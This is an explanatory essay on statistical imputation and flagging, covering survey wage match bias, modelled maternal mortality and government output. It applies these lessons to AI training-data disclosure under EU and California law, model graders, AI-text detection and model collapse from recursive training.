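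The table also leaves out rents, which BLS collects in a separate survey. It therefore shows no carry-forward imputation in any month since November 2025, even though the October rents that BLS carried forward were still affecting the index. Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026) put nonresponse in the rent survey at roughly 40 percent of observations. Shelter is the largest component of the index, so a reader who relied on the table alone would miss much of the imputation.

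### When data change hands

Flags are easy to lose when one organisation sends data to another. Many statistical agencies exchange data in a common format called SDMX, and SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) provides a short code to attach to each number. These are some of the codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Normal value |
| E | Estimated by the agency that sent the data |
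| I | Imputed by the agency that received the data |
| U | Low reliability |
| L | Missing: the data exist, but nobody collected them |
| M | Missing: the data cannot exist |
| _U | Status unknown |
| X | Status unavailable from an external organisation |

Users can tell from the code, E or I, whom to ask about an estimate. Neither code records the method, which has to go in a free-text comment. The code M would suit the dry wetland, which has no water chemistry to measure.

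The default is worrying because, where the code is optional and the sender omits it, the recipient can assume A, the code for a normal value. An imputed number that loses its flag before it reaches the recipient is then treated as normal. This is the reverse of the NCES rule on blanks. The November 2025 revision added the codes _U and X, the latter partly for data from organisations that use no flags. Both are more accurate than A, but only if someone enters them.

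### What AI developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The requirement applies to models that reached the EU market from August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

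The section on synthetic data requires the provider to state whether it trained the model on the outputs of another AI model, what kind of data these were (text, images and so on), and which models produced them. AI feedback in reinforcement learning counts, so a provider that uses a model grader's preferences in training must answer "yes".

The provider does not have to state how much of its training data was model-generated. To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks only for the total size of the training data, in three very broad ranges. For text, the top range starts at 10 trillion tokens. A provider whose text was 1 percent model-generated and one whose text was 90 percent model-generated could give identical answers on the form. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found a 3-billion-parameter open model in the same size range as the largest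 commercial ones. He also notes that nobody audits the answers.

The section's boundaries are also loose. It excludes using models to "clean or enrich data", for example by adding text descriptions to images. Training on rephrased web pages looks to me like training on a model's output, but a provider might argue that the rephrasing is enrichment. The question about synthetic data concerns only data made by the provider or on its behalf, and a public data set goes in another section even if a model wrote all of it. A developer whose only synthetic text was FinePhrase, the open set of rephrased web pages, could therefore truthfully answer "no".

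Three large developers have published summaries using the form: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| Summary | Models that generated the data | Purpose of the data | Amount |
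|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | Filling in scarce domains, languages, tasks and formats | Not given |
| Anthropic | Only types, such as "large language models", and some unreleased Anthropic models | Not given | Not given |
| Google | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly unnamed internal models | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI's summary is the most informative of these. Google uses a single summary for models from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a reader can't tell which of them were trained on text generated by which others. In statistical terms, each company has flagged its data set as a whole and, at best, named part of the method.

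The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seem to need one but for which the lab couldn't find one. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Some small developers do much better, and the French company Pleias gets an A+ on both. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains of ambiguous language about synthetic data, even though the form has explicit fields for it.

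California's law requires even less. Developers must disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation" in developing the system, but explaining why is optional (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). X.AI has challenged the law. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend it while the case continues (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). By July the dispute was before a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute supports disclosure (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

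Neither law clearly requires a developer to disclose that a model graded its published test results. The EU form covers only training. California's law counts testing and validation as training, but it defines synthetic data generation as making artificial data that share some statistical characteristics of "seed data". A grader's "pass" doesn't fit that definition well.

Companies' reports vary in how much detail they give about synthetic data. Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, mentions it in a sentence that also lists public web information and other data sets. The technical reports on Trinity Large and Nemotron 3 Ultra give token counts or numbers of examples, which are close to an imputation rate. NVIDIA also names the model that wrote a particular set of commands, which is close to a method flag. Arcee and NVIDIA both release their models' weights, so they may have less to protect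 than OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, publishing the synthetic share of the whole training run as a single percentage would reveal much less than a full recipe, so the trade-secret argument against it seems fairly weak.

A percentage would also show changes. Providers must update the EU summary when they train a model further on new data, but a yes-or-no answer stays the same even if the share of generated text grows. If BLS had disclosed only whether it used different-cell imputation, nobody outside the agency would have noticed the rise from 9 to 36 percent.

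### AI text that arrives without a flag

Everything so far concerns text that developers know a model produced. OpenAI and Anthropic also list Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, among their sources. Models wrote some of those pages, but developers who download them aren't told which ones. Watermarks offer limited help because the ones OpenAI describes in its guidance on the AI Act are for images and audio, not text.

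Estimates of how much web text is AI-written depend heavily on how "AI-written" is defined. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to a model. By that measure, about half of new articles from late 2024 onward were AI-generated. Ahrefs, another marketing firm, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent were entirely AI-written.

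Both figures describe new pages. A crawl also contains many years of older pages, and developers filter what they download, so the share in a training set is probably lower than Graphite's figure of half. People outside those companies can't easily tell how much lower.

The estimates are also only as good as the detectors. Graphite's wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT's release and missed 0.6 percent of articles that GPT-4o had written for the test. If those error rates hold, the true share follows from the flagged share:

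true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

With half of the articles flagged, this gives 0.458 ÷ 0.952, or 48 percent, so the detector's errors barely change the estimate. But the miss rate was measured on unedited text from one model. If the detector missed 30 percent of text from newer models, or of AI-generated text that people had edited, the same flagged share would imply that 70 percent of articles were AI-generated.

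Some detectors do better. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, on medium-length and long passages. An open-source detector did far worse. These results, too, apply only to the models tested.

Marking individual pages is harder than estimating a total. In a collection where 10 percent of the pages are AI-written, a detector with Graphite's error rates would correctly flag 9.9 percent of all pages and wrongly flag another 3.8 percent, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong. A detector's flag is itself an imputed value, and it should be labeled with the detector's name and score so that nobody later mistakes it for a record of who wrote the page.

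### A flag record for AI data

Here is how the agencies' rules might apply to two invented records. One is a training example that a model made by rewriting a web page, and the other is a test answer that a model graded.

| Field | Training example | Graded test answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value used | Five questions and answers about bridge maintenance | Pass |
| Status | Model-generated from a source document | Imputed |
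| Method | Rephrasing, prompt version 3 | Model grader, rubric version 2, pass mark 7 out of 10 |
| Model used | Model A, May 2026 version | Model B, September 2026 version |
| Original kept | The web page as crawled on 14 March 2026 | The full answer and the grader's raw score, 7 out of 10 |
| Status of the source | Unknown; detector C gave a score of 0.31 | Question written by a person |
| Human check | None | Not collected; answer not in the human-labelled sample |
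| Weight | Used twice in training | 1 of 1,000 questions |

No field is blank. The web page's status is "unknown" because a low detector score doesn't prove that a person wrote it. For the test answer, "not collected" means that nobody asked for a human grade, not that a grader tried and couldn't decide. The raw score matters because this answer only just passed, and anyone who prefers a pass mark of 8 can use the score to recalculate the result. If a person grades the answer later, the developer should keep both grades to measure the model's grading error.

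Storing all this would take little space. Most of the details are the same for millions of records, so each record needs only a short code that points to a shared list. At 20 bytes per document, codes for 10 billion documents would take 200 gigabytes, while the text of a 17-trillion-token training set takes roughly 70 terabytes.

The weights let the developer calculate an imputation rate for the finished model. Suppose the training collection has 6 trillion tokens of text written by people and 1 trillion generated by a model, and the new model trains on the generated text four times and the rest once. Generated text is then 14 percent of the collection but 40 percent of what the model trained on. Under a rule like NCES's, the developer would publish the 40 percent figure.

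## How do imputed values distort the relationships people study?

An imputed value can be good enough for estimating an average but still bias a comparison between groups. Suppose Eli belongs to a union and Dev does not. The hot deck gave Eli Dev's wage of $38, a reasonable guess for an electrician with eight years' experience, but the data now contain a union member with a nonunion wage. Anyone who uses many such records to estimate how much unions raise pay will get too small a number.

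Imputation can make a relationship look weaker than it is if the imputer ignored that relationship when filling in the missing values. If the imputer assumed the relationship, the imputed values will appear to support it, whether or not it is real.

### How a real difference shrinks

Economists who study the US union wage gap, or how much more union members earn than similar nonunion workers, rely mainly on the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey. Many people in it don't report their earnings, so the Census Bureau fills them in with a method called a hot deck. *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (Hirsch, 2003) describes how the hot deck sorted workers into 14,976 cells by schooling, age, occupation, hours, sex, and whether they received tips, commissions or overtime. It then filled in each missing wage with one reported by another worker in the same cell. The matching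 didn't use union membership, and since most workers aren't in unions, most union members who didn't report their earnings were given a nonunion worker's wage.

Hirsch and Schumacher (2003), in *Match Bias in Wage Gap Estimates Due to Earnings Imputation*, work out how much this matters. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let U and N be the true average wages of union and nonunion workers, m the share of each group with imputed wages, and D the average wage of the donors. Because the imputer ignores union membership, D is the same for both groups:

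measured union average = (1 − m) × U + m × D

measured nonunion average = (1 − m) × N + m × D

Subtracting the second line from the first removes D:

measured gap = (1 − m) × (U − N)

The imputed part of the sample has no gap, so the gap in the whole sample shrinks by the share of the sample that is imputed. Better donors of the same kind wouldn't prevent this, because D cancels out. As Hirsch points out, the gap would shrink even if nonresponse were random.

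The formula fits the data well. For private-sector workers in 2001, Hirsch puts the gap at 0.13 log points with the imputed wages included and at 0.18 after correcting for match bias. (These are differences in the logarithm of wages, equivalent to about 14 and 20 percent.) About 30 percent of workers had imputed wages, so the formula gives a measured gap of 0.7 × 0.18, or 0.126, close to the 0.13 in the data. An analyst can undo the bias by dividing the measured gap by 1 − m.

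In practice a hot deck is rarely completely blind to union membership. The more general formula adds up the two kinds of mismatch:

share of the gap lost = mᵤ × (1 − pᵤ) + mₙ × pₙ

mᵤ and mₙ are the imputation rates for union and nonunion workers, and pᵤ and pₙ are the shares of each group's donors who belong to a union. If a unionised teacher doesn't answer, the donor may well be another teacher, who is quite likely to be in the union too. That raises pᵤ and reduces the loss. This may partly explain why *Five Decades of Union Wages, Nonunion Wages, and Union Wage Gaps* (Macpherson and Hirsch 2021) estimates a loss of only about 25 percent for a sample that includes the public sector, although roughly a third of the sample's earnings are imputed. Controlling for occupation in the analysis increases the loss, because it removes some of the real variation in union membership but leaves the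 mismatches in place.

Match bias can also create a false trend. Until 1978 the CPS files left missing earnings blank. From 1979 they contained imputed earnings, and the estimated union wage gap fell sharply. H. Gregg Lewis, whose surveys of the research helped establish a consensus that the gap was about 15 percent, used the 1979 data without knowing about the change. Macpherson and Hirsch write that Lewis distrusted the result and played it down. Richard Freeman, another labour economist, was also sceptical, because union contracts of the time contained no wage concessions that would explain the drop. Hirsch attributes the drop largely to the imputed wages.

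The share of workers whose earnings the Current Population Survey imputed rose gradually, from about 15 percent between 1979 and 1993 to about 30 percent by 2001. As it rose, a true earnings gap that stayed at 0.20 log points would have appeared to shrink from 0.17 to 0.14.

Researchers who wanted to remove the imputed wages often had trouble finding them. From 1989 to 1993 the flags marked only about a fifth of them, and for 1994 and most of 1995 there were no valid flags. Hirsch and Schumacher found the unflagged wages from the earlier period by checking whether the unedited earnings field was blank, which is a good reason to keep original values in the file. For 1994 and 1995, Macpherson and Hirsch had to scale up the measured gap using the bias they found in the next two years.

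Even 0.18 may be too low, because some workers misreport whether they belong to a union. Hirsch calculates that the gap is 0.24 if 2 percent of workers misreport. That figure is much less certain, because the 2 percent is an assumption and the evidence on misreporting comes from a small check in 1977.

### When the match is only rough

A hot deck can also distort a relationship it does take into account, if its categories are too broad. Suppose each extra year of schooling adds exactly $1 to the hourly wage, and the hot deck sorts workers into two groups, with 10 to 12 and 13 to 15 years of schooling. It draws donors at random within each group, and every year of schooling has equally many workers. With 30 percent of wages imputed, the averages come out like this:

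| Years of schooling | True average wage | Measured average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 | $20.30 |
| 11 | $21 | $21.00 |
| 12 | $22 | $21.70 |
| 13 | $23 | $23.30 |
| 14 | $24 | $24.00 |
| 15 | $25 | $24.70 |

Within each group, a year of schooling now seems to add only 70 cents, while the step from 12 to 13 years seems to add $1.60. The larger increase appears only because the border between two groups falls there, but an economist might conclude that starting college pays unusually well. Bollinger and Hirsch (2006) find this pattern for both schooling and age in *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey*.

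Narrower cells would reduce the problem, but many would soon have no donors. Twenty variables with three categories each would make about 3.5 billion cells (Hokayem, Raghunathan and Rothbaum 2017, *Match Bias or Nonignorable Nonresponse*). For the CPS's annual income supplement, the source of official US poverty figures, the Census Bureau therefore starts with a very detailed match and drops or broadens variables until it finds a donor. For one common type of missing earnings, the most detailed level has more than 620 billion combinations, and only 6.8 percent of the missing cases have a donor there. The match uses whether someone has children only at that level, so the imputation ignores it for the other 93 percent.

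### Removing the bias

If the imputation flags are reliable, an analyst can remove most match bias fairly easily. *Using Matched Household and Administrative Data to Measure Response Bias in Earnings* (Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues) lists four ways, the simplest of which is to drop everyone with imputed earnings. *Union Wages, Nonunion Wages, and Union Wage Gaps* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Even, 2025) drops them from its 1973 to 2024 series, except in the two years without usable flags.

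The second option is to reweight the remaining respondents by one divided by their probability of responding. If only half of the electricians report their wages, each one who does counts twice. The third option is to keep the whole sample and apply a correction formula, a more elaborate version of dividing by 1 − m. The analyst can also discard the agency's imputations and make new ones from all the variables in the analysis.

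Bollinger and colleagues report that the four methods give very similar results. Reweighting the respondents, which Bollinger and Hirsch find attractive, needs neither a new imputation model nor a complicated formula. But dropping imputed earners may still leave a little bias. According to Hirsch, people who don't report earnings tend to have characteristics that go with a larger union wage gap, so estimates from respondents alone slightly understate the average gap.

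All four methods assume that earnings are missing at random. Bollinger and colleagues tested this by linking the annual supplement for 2006 to 2011 to tax records for full-time, year-round workers. Nonresponse was highest among people with very low and very high earnings, and fairly constant in between. The effect on the difference between men and women is striking:

| | Men's hourly wage | Women's hourly wage | Difference |
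|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents, survey | $27.11 | $20.94 | $6.18 |
| Respondents, tax records | $27.05 | $20.01 | $7.04 |
| Nonrespondents, imputed | $26.81 | $20.22 | $6.59 |
| Nonrespondents, tax records | $29.06 | $19.31 | $9.75 |

Among nonrespondents, the imputed difference is $3.16 smaller than the difference in the tax records. Simple match bias doesn't explain this, because the hot deck matches on sex. A similar shortfall of about 86 cents appears among people who reported their earnings, so some of the $3.16 presumably comes from differences between the survey and the tax records. The rest suggests that men and women who decline to answer differ from the donors who stand in for them, which reweighting the donors can't fix. A note from the Social Security Administration (2024) describes the researchers' later advice to replace survey earnings with linked administrative earnings where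 possible.

Agencies can also improve the imputation itself. Hokayem and colleagues replaced the hot deck with regression models that could use many more variables. In the 2011 supplement, this raised the estimated poverty rate from 15.1 to 15.9 percent overall and from 27.4 to 29.8 percent for Black Americans, but lowered it from 22.1 to 21.0 percent for children. Adding tax records to the models raised the overall rate only slightly, to 16.0 percent.

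The researchers describe the first change as a correction for match bias, but it may include other effects. The new models also raised the top 1 percent's share of income from 7.8 to 12.9 percent, which seems a large increase to attribute to extra match variables alone. Still, the poverty figures show that the choice of variables can affect an official statistic as well as academic estimates of the union gap.

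### When the imputer assumed the answer

So far the imputed values have shown no gap, or a blurred one. Suppose instead that the imputer's model contains a gap of its own. If the imputation rate is the same in both groups, the formula becomes

measured gap = (1 − m) × true gap + m × assumed gap

Match bias is the case where the imputer assumes a gap of zero. If the imputer assumes too large a gap, the measured gap will also be too large. As m approaches 1, the analyst measures only what the imputer assumed. This circularity is harder to notice than match bias because the imputer chose a plausible assumption, so the result usually looks plausible too.

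Many poor countries, for example, don't register every death, or don't record which deaths resulted from pregnancy or childbirth. UN agencies fill the gaps in maternal mortality data with a statistical model. Their first estimates, published in 1996, covered 174 countries for the year 1990. The figures for 77 of those countries came entirely from the model, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation.

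The UN model has changed since then, but it still relies on related data where deaths are poorly recorded. Ward, Atun and colleagues describe the 2023 version in *Assessing differences in country-level estimates of maternal mortality*. It predicts the share of deaths among women of reproductive age that are maternal, using GDP per person, the fertility rate and the share of births with a skilled attendant. They write that GDP is the largest driver of trends in models of this type. GDP is a useful predictor because, as *Temporal Models for Demographic and Global Health Outcomes in Multiple Populations* explains, health and national income are often strongly associated, and GDP estimates are available almost everywhere.

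The results become misleading when someone uses them to study income. Suppose a country with twice the income truly has 30 fewer maternal deaths per 100,000 births, but the model assumes 60 fewer. If half the countries have modelled figures, the published estimates will show a difference of about 45. The modelled figures will also fall too close to the line, as Eli's regression wage did, so the relationship will look more regular than it is. The model learns its assumption from countries with data, but countries that can't count their maternal deaths may differ from those that can, and the modelled figures can't show whether they do.

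Researchers can easily use imputed values circularly. *Correlates of maternal mortality in developing countries* examines factors associated with maternal mortality in 82 low- and lower-middle-income countries. According to its methods section, the mortality figures came directly from death registration for 62 countries with relatively complete records, and from a regression model for the rest. Most of the 62 are presumably richer than the countries in the study, so most of the study's figures probably came from the model. If the regression used income or skilled birth attendance as a predictor, any association the study found between that predictor and mortality would come partly from the model.

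The World Bank notes that health often correlates with income and that GDP per person is an input to the maternal mortality estimates. Because the estimates are partly based on GDP, they aren't independent evidence of that correlation.

Warnings against misusing the estimates date back at least to the UN agencies' report on maternal mortality in 2000, available from UNFPA, the UN's population agency. It has a section headed "What should they NOT be used for?" and another on why the estimates can't be used for trends. The warning about trends is closely related to circularity, because a country's modelled figure can fall when its GDP rises even if nobody has counted fewer deaths.

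The same caution applies to explanations of progress. The foreword to WHO's *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023* (2025) says Rwanda and Sri Lanka greatly reduced maternal mortality by expanding midwifery and rural health care. That may well be right, and records from those countries could support it. But if a model uses skilled birth attendance as a predictor, its estimate of maternal mortality falls when midwives attend more births, whether or not fewer women die.

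The estimates are still useful. Someone deciding where to send midwives needs a figure for every country, and income is a sensible clue. A researcher who wants to know how income affects maternal deaths could use only countries with their own data, or compare estimates from a differently built model. Ward and colleagues' model simulates individual women's lives, including pregnancies, complications and access to care. Its estimates of maternal deaths in 2020 were on average 43 percent higher per country than the UN's. But it has its own assumptions about care, so it would be a poor way to find out whether access to care matters.

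### Government output measured by its cost

An even clearer case is how national accounts used to measure government output. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians valued their output at the cost of producing it, such as teachers' pay and school upkeep. Productivity is output divided by inputs, and because this method made output grow at the same rate as inputs, measured productivity growth was always zero.

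Suppose a school teaches the same number of children equally well with 10 percent fewer resources. Its true productivity rises by 11 percent, but the old method records a 10 percent fall in output and no change in productivity. If a researcher used such accounts to show that government productivity was stagnant, the result would only reflect the accounting method.

Britain began to replace this method in 1998 with direct measures, such as the number of pupils taught and operations performed. In 2005 a review led by the economist Tony Atkinson supported the change and recommended adjusting the counts for quality. Without that adjustment, doubling class sizes would look like a large gain in productivity. Because of the change, measured output fell in 2020 when schools closed and hospitals postponed operations, even though most staff were still being paid. British statisticians have kept the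 old assumption for services such as defence, where it is hard to say what to count.

### What the imputer needs to know

Statisticians discuss the fit between imputation and analysis under the name congeniality. Meng (1994), in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, calls an analysis "uncongenial" to an imputation model if the analysis can't be derived from that model. Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, give two formal conditions for congeniality. First, the analyst's estimate and its variance must be what some Bayesian model, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them with data, would produce from complete data. Second, that model must predict the missing values in the same way as the imputer's:

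P_imputer(Ymis | Yobs) = P_analyst(Ymis | Yobs)

If both conditions hold, multiple imputation gives the same answer as fitting the analyst's model directly to the incomplete data, apart from the random error of using a limited number of copies. The union example fails the second condition because the analyst's model allows union members to earn more than other workers of the same age and occupation, while the imputer predicts the same wage for both.

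Exact congeniality is a demanding standard. In an example from Xie and Meng, the imputer and analyst agree that the data follow a normal distribution, but the analysis is uncongenial because the analyst estimates the distribution's centre with the median instead of the mean.

An imputation model should contain whatever the analyst will study. For missing confounders, which are variables that affect both a treatment and its outcome, D'Agostino McGowan (2025) specifies in *The Role of Congeniality in Multiple Imputation for Doubly Robust Causal Estimation* that the imputation model must include every variable in the later analysis, in the same form. For example, if the analyst lets the effect of experience differ between union and nonunion workers, the imputation model must allow for that too. "Doubly robust" methods combine a model of who gets the treatment with a model of the outcome, and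 normally work if either model is right, but D'Agostino McGowan finds that they don't protect against a bad imputation model.

The rule also covers the outcome. Suppose some workers' experience is missing but their wages are known, and an analyst wants to know how experience affects wages. The imputer should use wages to fill in experience, because leaving them out would weaken the relationship, as with match bias. The imputer should estimate the link from workers with both values and add random error to each prediction. This can look circular, but the imputed records then repeat the pattern in the complete ones without exaggerating it. They provide no new evidence about the link, so the analyst shouldn't count them as additional observations of it.

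Experts also leave necessary variables out of imputation models. D'Agostino McGowan cites two published comparisons of imputation methods, one that omitted the outcome and another that omitted the treatment.

The requirements are looser if the outcome is missing. With doubly robust methods and data missing at random, the imputer can leave out other variables without biasing the estimated effect, as long as the treated and the untreated have separate imputation models. Leaving those variables out may still make the estimate less precise. For the union gap, this would mean predicting union members' missing wages from those of other union members, and nonunion workers' missing wages from those of other nonunion workers.

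An uncongenial imputation can also improve an analysis. Xie and Meng observe that the mismatch often arises because the imputer uses more sophisticated methods for the missing data than later users could. In the NCES example, an imputer with access to the colleges' records could fill in the missing majors and, if the records are right, remove the bias. Users without those records couldn't have built that imputation model themselves, but they benefit from its results.

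Meng argues that this is typical when the imputations are sensible, because users who analyse incomplete data themselves often rely on convenient but unrealistic assumptions about nonresponse. The usual variance formula can still be wrong in such cases, and Xie and Meng offer more cautious replacements. Extra information in the imputation model therefore usually helps, while leaving out a variable can seriously distort the results.

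An agency can't predict every question researchers will ask of a public data set, and a hot deck can use only a few variables. The agency can at least publish the list of variables it used, so researchers know which relationships they should study with observed values only.

### Both errors in AI data

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot serves speakers of two dialects equally well. The developer has 10,000 conversations, half in each dialect. People rate a random 3,000 of them and find the chatbot helpful in 80 percent of conversations in the first dialect and 60 percent in the second. A model labels the other 7,000 after software has rewritten them in the standard language, so the model's input doesn't show which dialect was used.

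If the model's labels show the same success rate for both dialects, the measured gap in the full data set will be 0.3 × 20, or 6 points, and the developer might conclude that the chatbot has only a small problem. The rewritten conversations may still contain signs that the chatbot misunderstood the user, in which case the measured gap would be between 6 and 20 points. The easiest remedy is to drop the model's labels for this comparison. The 3,000 human ratings give a gap of 20 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the developer loses little by ignoring the rest.

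Telling the model which dialect each user speaks might not help. A statistician who adds union membership to an imputation model estimates its effect from workers in the same survey, but a language model may instead apply an assumption from its training data. If its ratings are based on a gap of 35 points between the dialects, the measured gap will be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 35, or 30.5 points. To follow the statisticians' rule, the developer would have to estimate the effect of dialect from the human ratings. A grader that gives inflated scores to models related to it can similarly distort a comparison between models.

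Simulated survey respondents carry a greater risk of circularity because there may be no observed values at all. Suppose a researcher has a model answer a question about a new tax as 1,000 invented people, half with high incomes and half with low. In the simulated answers, 70 percent of high-income respondents and 40 percent of low-income respondents support the tax. Among real people, the figures would be 55 and 50 percent. The researcher finds a 30-point gap with a standard error of about 3 points and reports that income strongly affects opinion.

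This is the maternal mortality problem with m equal to 1. The researcher has measured how income affects opinion in the model's answers. Simulating 100,000 people would cut the standard error to 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be 25 points too high. If the researcher left income out of the profiles and assigned it at random afterwards, the gap would be close to zero, which is also wrong. Either way, the researcher would need answers from real people to find the 5-point gap.

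## What happens when models are trained on model-generated data?

Suppose a sixth worker, Fay, is an electrician with six years and nine months of experience who also leaves the wage question blank. Her closest match is Eli, but his wage of $38 was copied from Dev. Copying it again would give Fay the pay of someone with over two years more experience than she has. Carla, who answered the question, is a closer match than Dev and earns $30. An agency can avoid this mistake by choosing donors only from people who answered.

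AI developers break this rule when they train a model on another model's text and then use the new model's text to train the next one. Experiments show that repeating this can ruin a model, but the damage depends heavily on whether the developer keeps the original data.

### Who may be a donor

The Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the rule when it fills in missing rents, using only homes whose rent it collected that month. When Bowman and Brown tested their random method for October 2025, they also excluded imputed rents from the history they used to calculate how often rents rise and fall.

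Statistics Canada makes the rule optional in Banff, its software for editing and imputing survey data, mainly economic. According to Statistics Canada's *Donor Imputation*, a user can set the donor pool to "ORIGINAL", which excludes records with imputed values, or to "ANY", which allows them. Staff can also mark a value as correct but too unusual to copy, as they might for the profit of a firm that sold its headquarters this year.

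Banff can also limit how often it uses one donor, though reuse is unlimited unless the user sets a cap. One way to set it is with a multiplier:

limit = multiplier × (records with gaps ÷ available donors)

If the multiplier is 4 and there are 300 records with gaps and 600 donors, each donor can fill at most two records. An archived edition of Statistics Canada's imputation guidelines recommends limiting donor reuse to control the variance of the estimates. Reuse can increase that variance greatly. For example, if 50 of 100 workers report a wage, donors are chosen independently of pay, and each respondent is a donor once, the average for all 100 is as precise as an average of 50 wages. If a single respondent fills all 50 gaps instead, it is only about as precise as an average of four.

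### What copying copies does

Using imputed values as donors causes problems even if the imputation model is right. Suppose electricians' wages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of $34 and a standard deviation of $5. A statistician fits a normal distribution to 100 wages, draws 100 new wages from it, fits another distribution to those, and so on.

Each fit uses the average of the 100 draws and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. The draws' own average always sits a little closer to them than the true centre does, so the variance comes out slightly too small. With n draws per round,

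expected variance after k rounds = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance.

For n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 percent each round, to about 37 percent of its original value after 100 rounds. The centre also drifts, because each round starts from the previous round's average and nothing corrects it back toward the original. The expected variance and the variance of the drifting centre always add up to the original variance. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation implied by the expected variance is about $3, and the centre is typically about $4 away from $34.

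Statisticians usually correct the small bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because a few runs develop an enormous variance. In any single run the changes multiply, so a fall of 10 percent followed by a rise of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original variance. After 100 rounds, a typical run has about 36 percent of its variance left with the correction and about 13 percent without it.

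The spread shrinks much more slowly when samples are larger. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of rounds before the spread disappears grows roughly in proportion to the number of draws per round. With a million draws per round, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by about 0.01 percent.

Rare things are much more likely to be lost. Suresh and colleagues also study a model that only learns how often each word occurs. By their formula, a word that appears three times in the original text has about a 60 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds, compared with about 0.6 percent for a word that appears 30 times. Once a word disappears, this kind of model can never produce it again.

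Under the agencies' rule, the statistician would draw every data set from the distribution fitted to the 100 observed wages. The expected variance would stay at 99 percent of the original however many data sets the statistician generated, because no distribution would be fitted to generated wages.

### Language models retrained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested whether language models degrade in a similar way. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial data set of the same size. They trained the next generation of the model on this data set and repeated the process over nine generations.

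The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. When later generations were trained without any original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round kept a random 10 percent of the original data, the increase was minor.

Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, as the wage example would predict. But they also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced, so they accumulated errors as well as losing variety. Shumailov and colleagues call this process "model collapse". In its early stage, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In its late stage, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data.

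The experiment exaggerates how much training on generated text narrows what models write. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. That narrows the text by itself, much as mean imputation narrows the spread of wages. The comparison of the two settings is also imperfect, because the models that kept some original data trained for ten passes and the others for five.

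In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) varied what happened to the old data. They trained four language models, ranging from 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new data set of the same size. The researchers either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to all the earlier data.

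Replacing the data made the error on held-out stories rise from round to round for every model. When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The models in the second condition also had more data to train on, so the researchers ran a version in which each round's data were entirely new but grew to the same size. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" here only means the data at the start of the loop.)

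The same paper explains the difference with linear regression. Let E be the error of the first model, which comes from noise in a limited sample. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, every round adds fresh noise of the same size:

error after n rounds = n × E

If all the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set. Its noise shifts the result by 1/i as much, and since the error is squared, it adds only 1/i²:

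error after n rounds = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of E:

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace them with a growing generated set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Accumulation breaks the agencies' rule on donors because generated text from every round stays in the pool. It works in this model because the original data stay in the pool too. Keeping the original data is a weaker requirement than the agencies' rule and much easier for a developer to meet.

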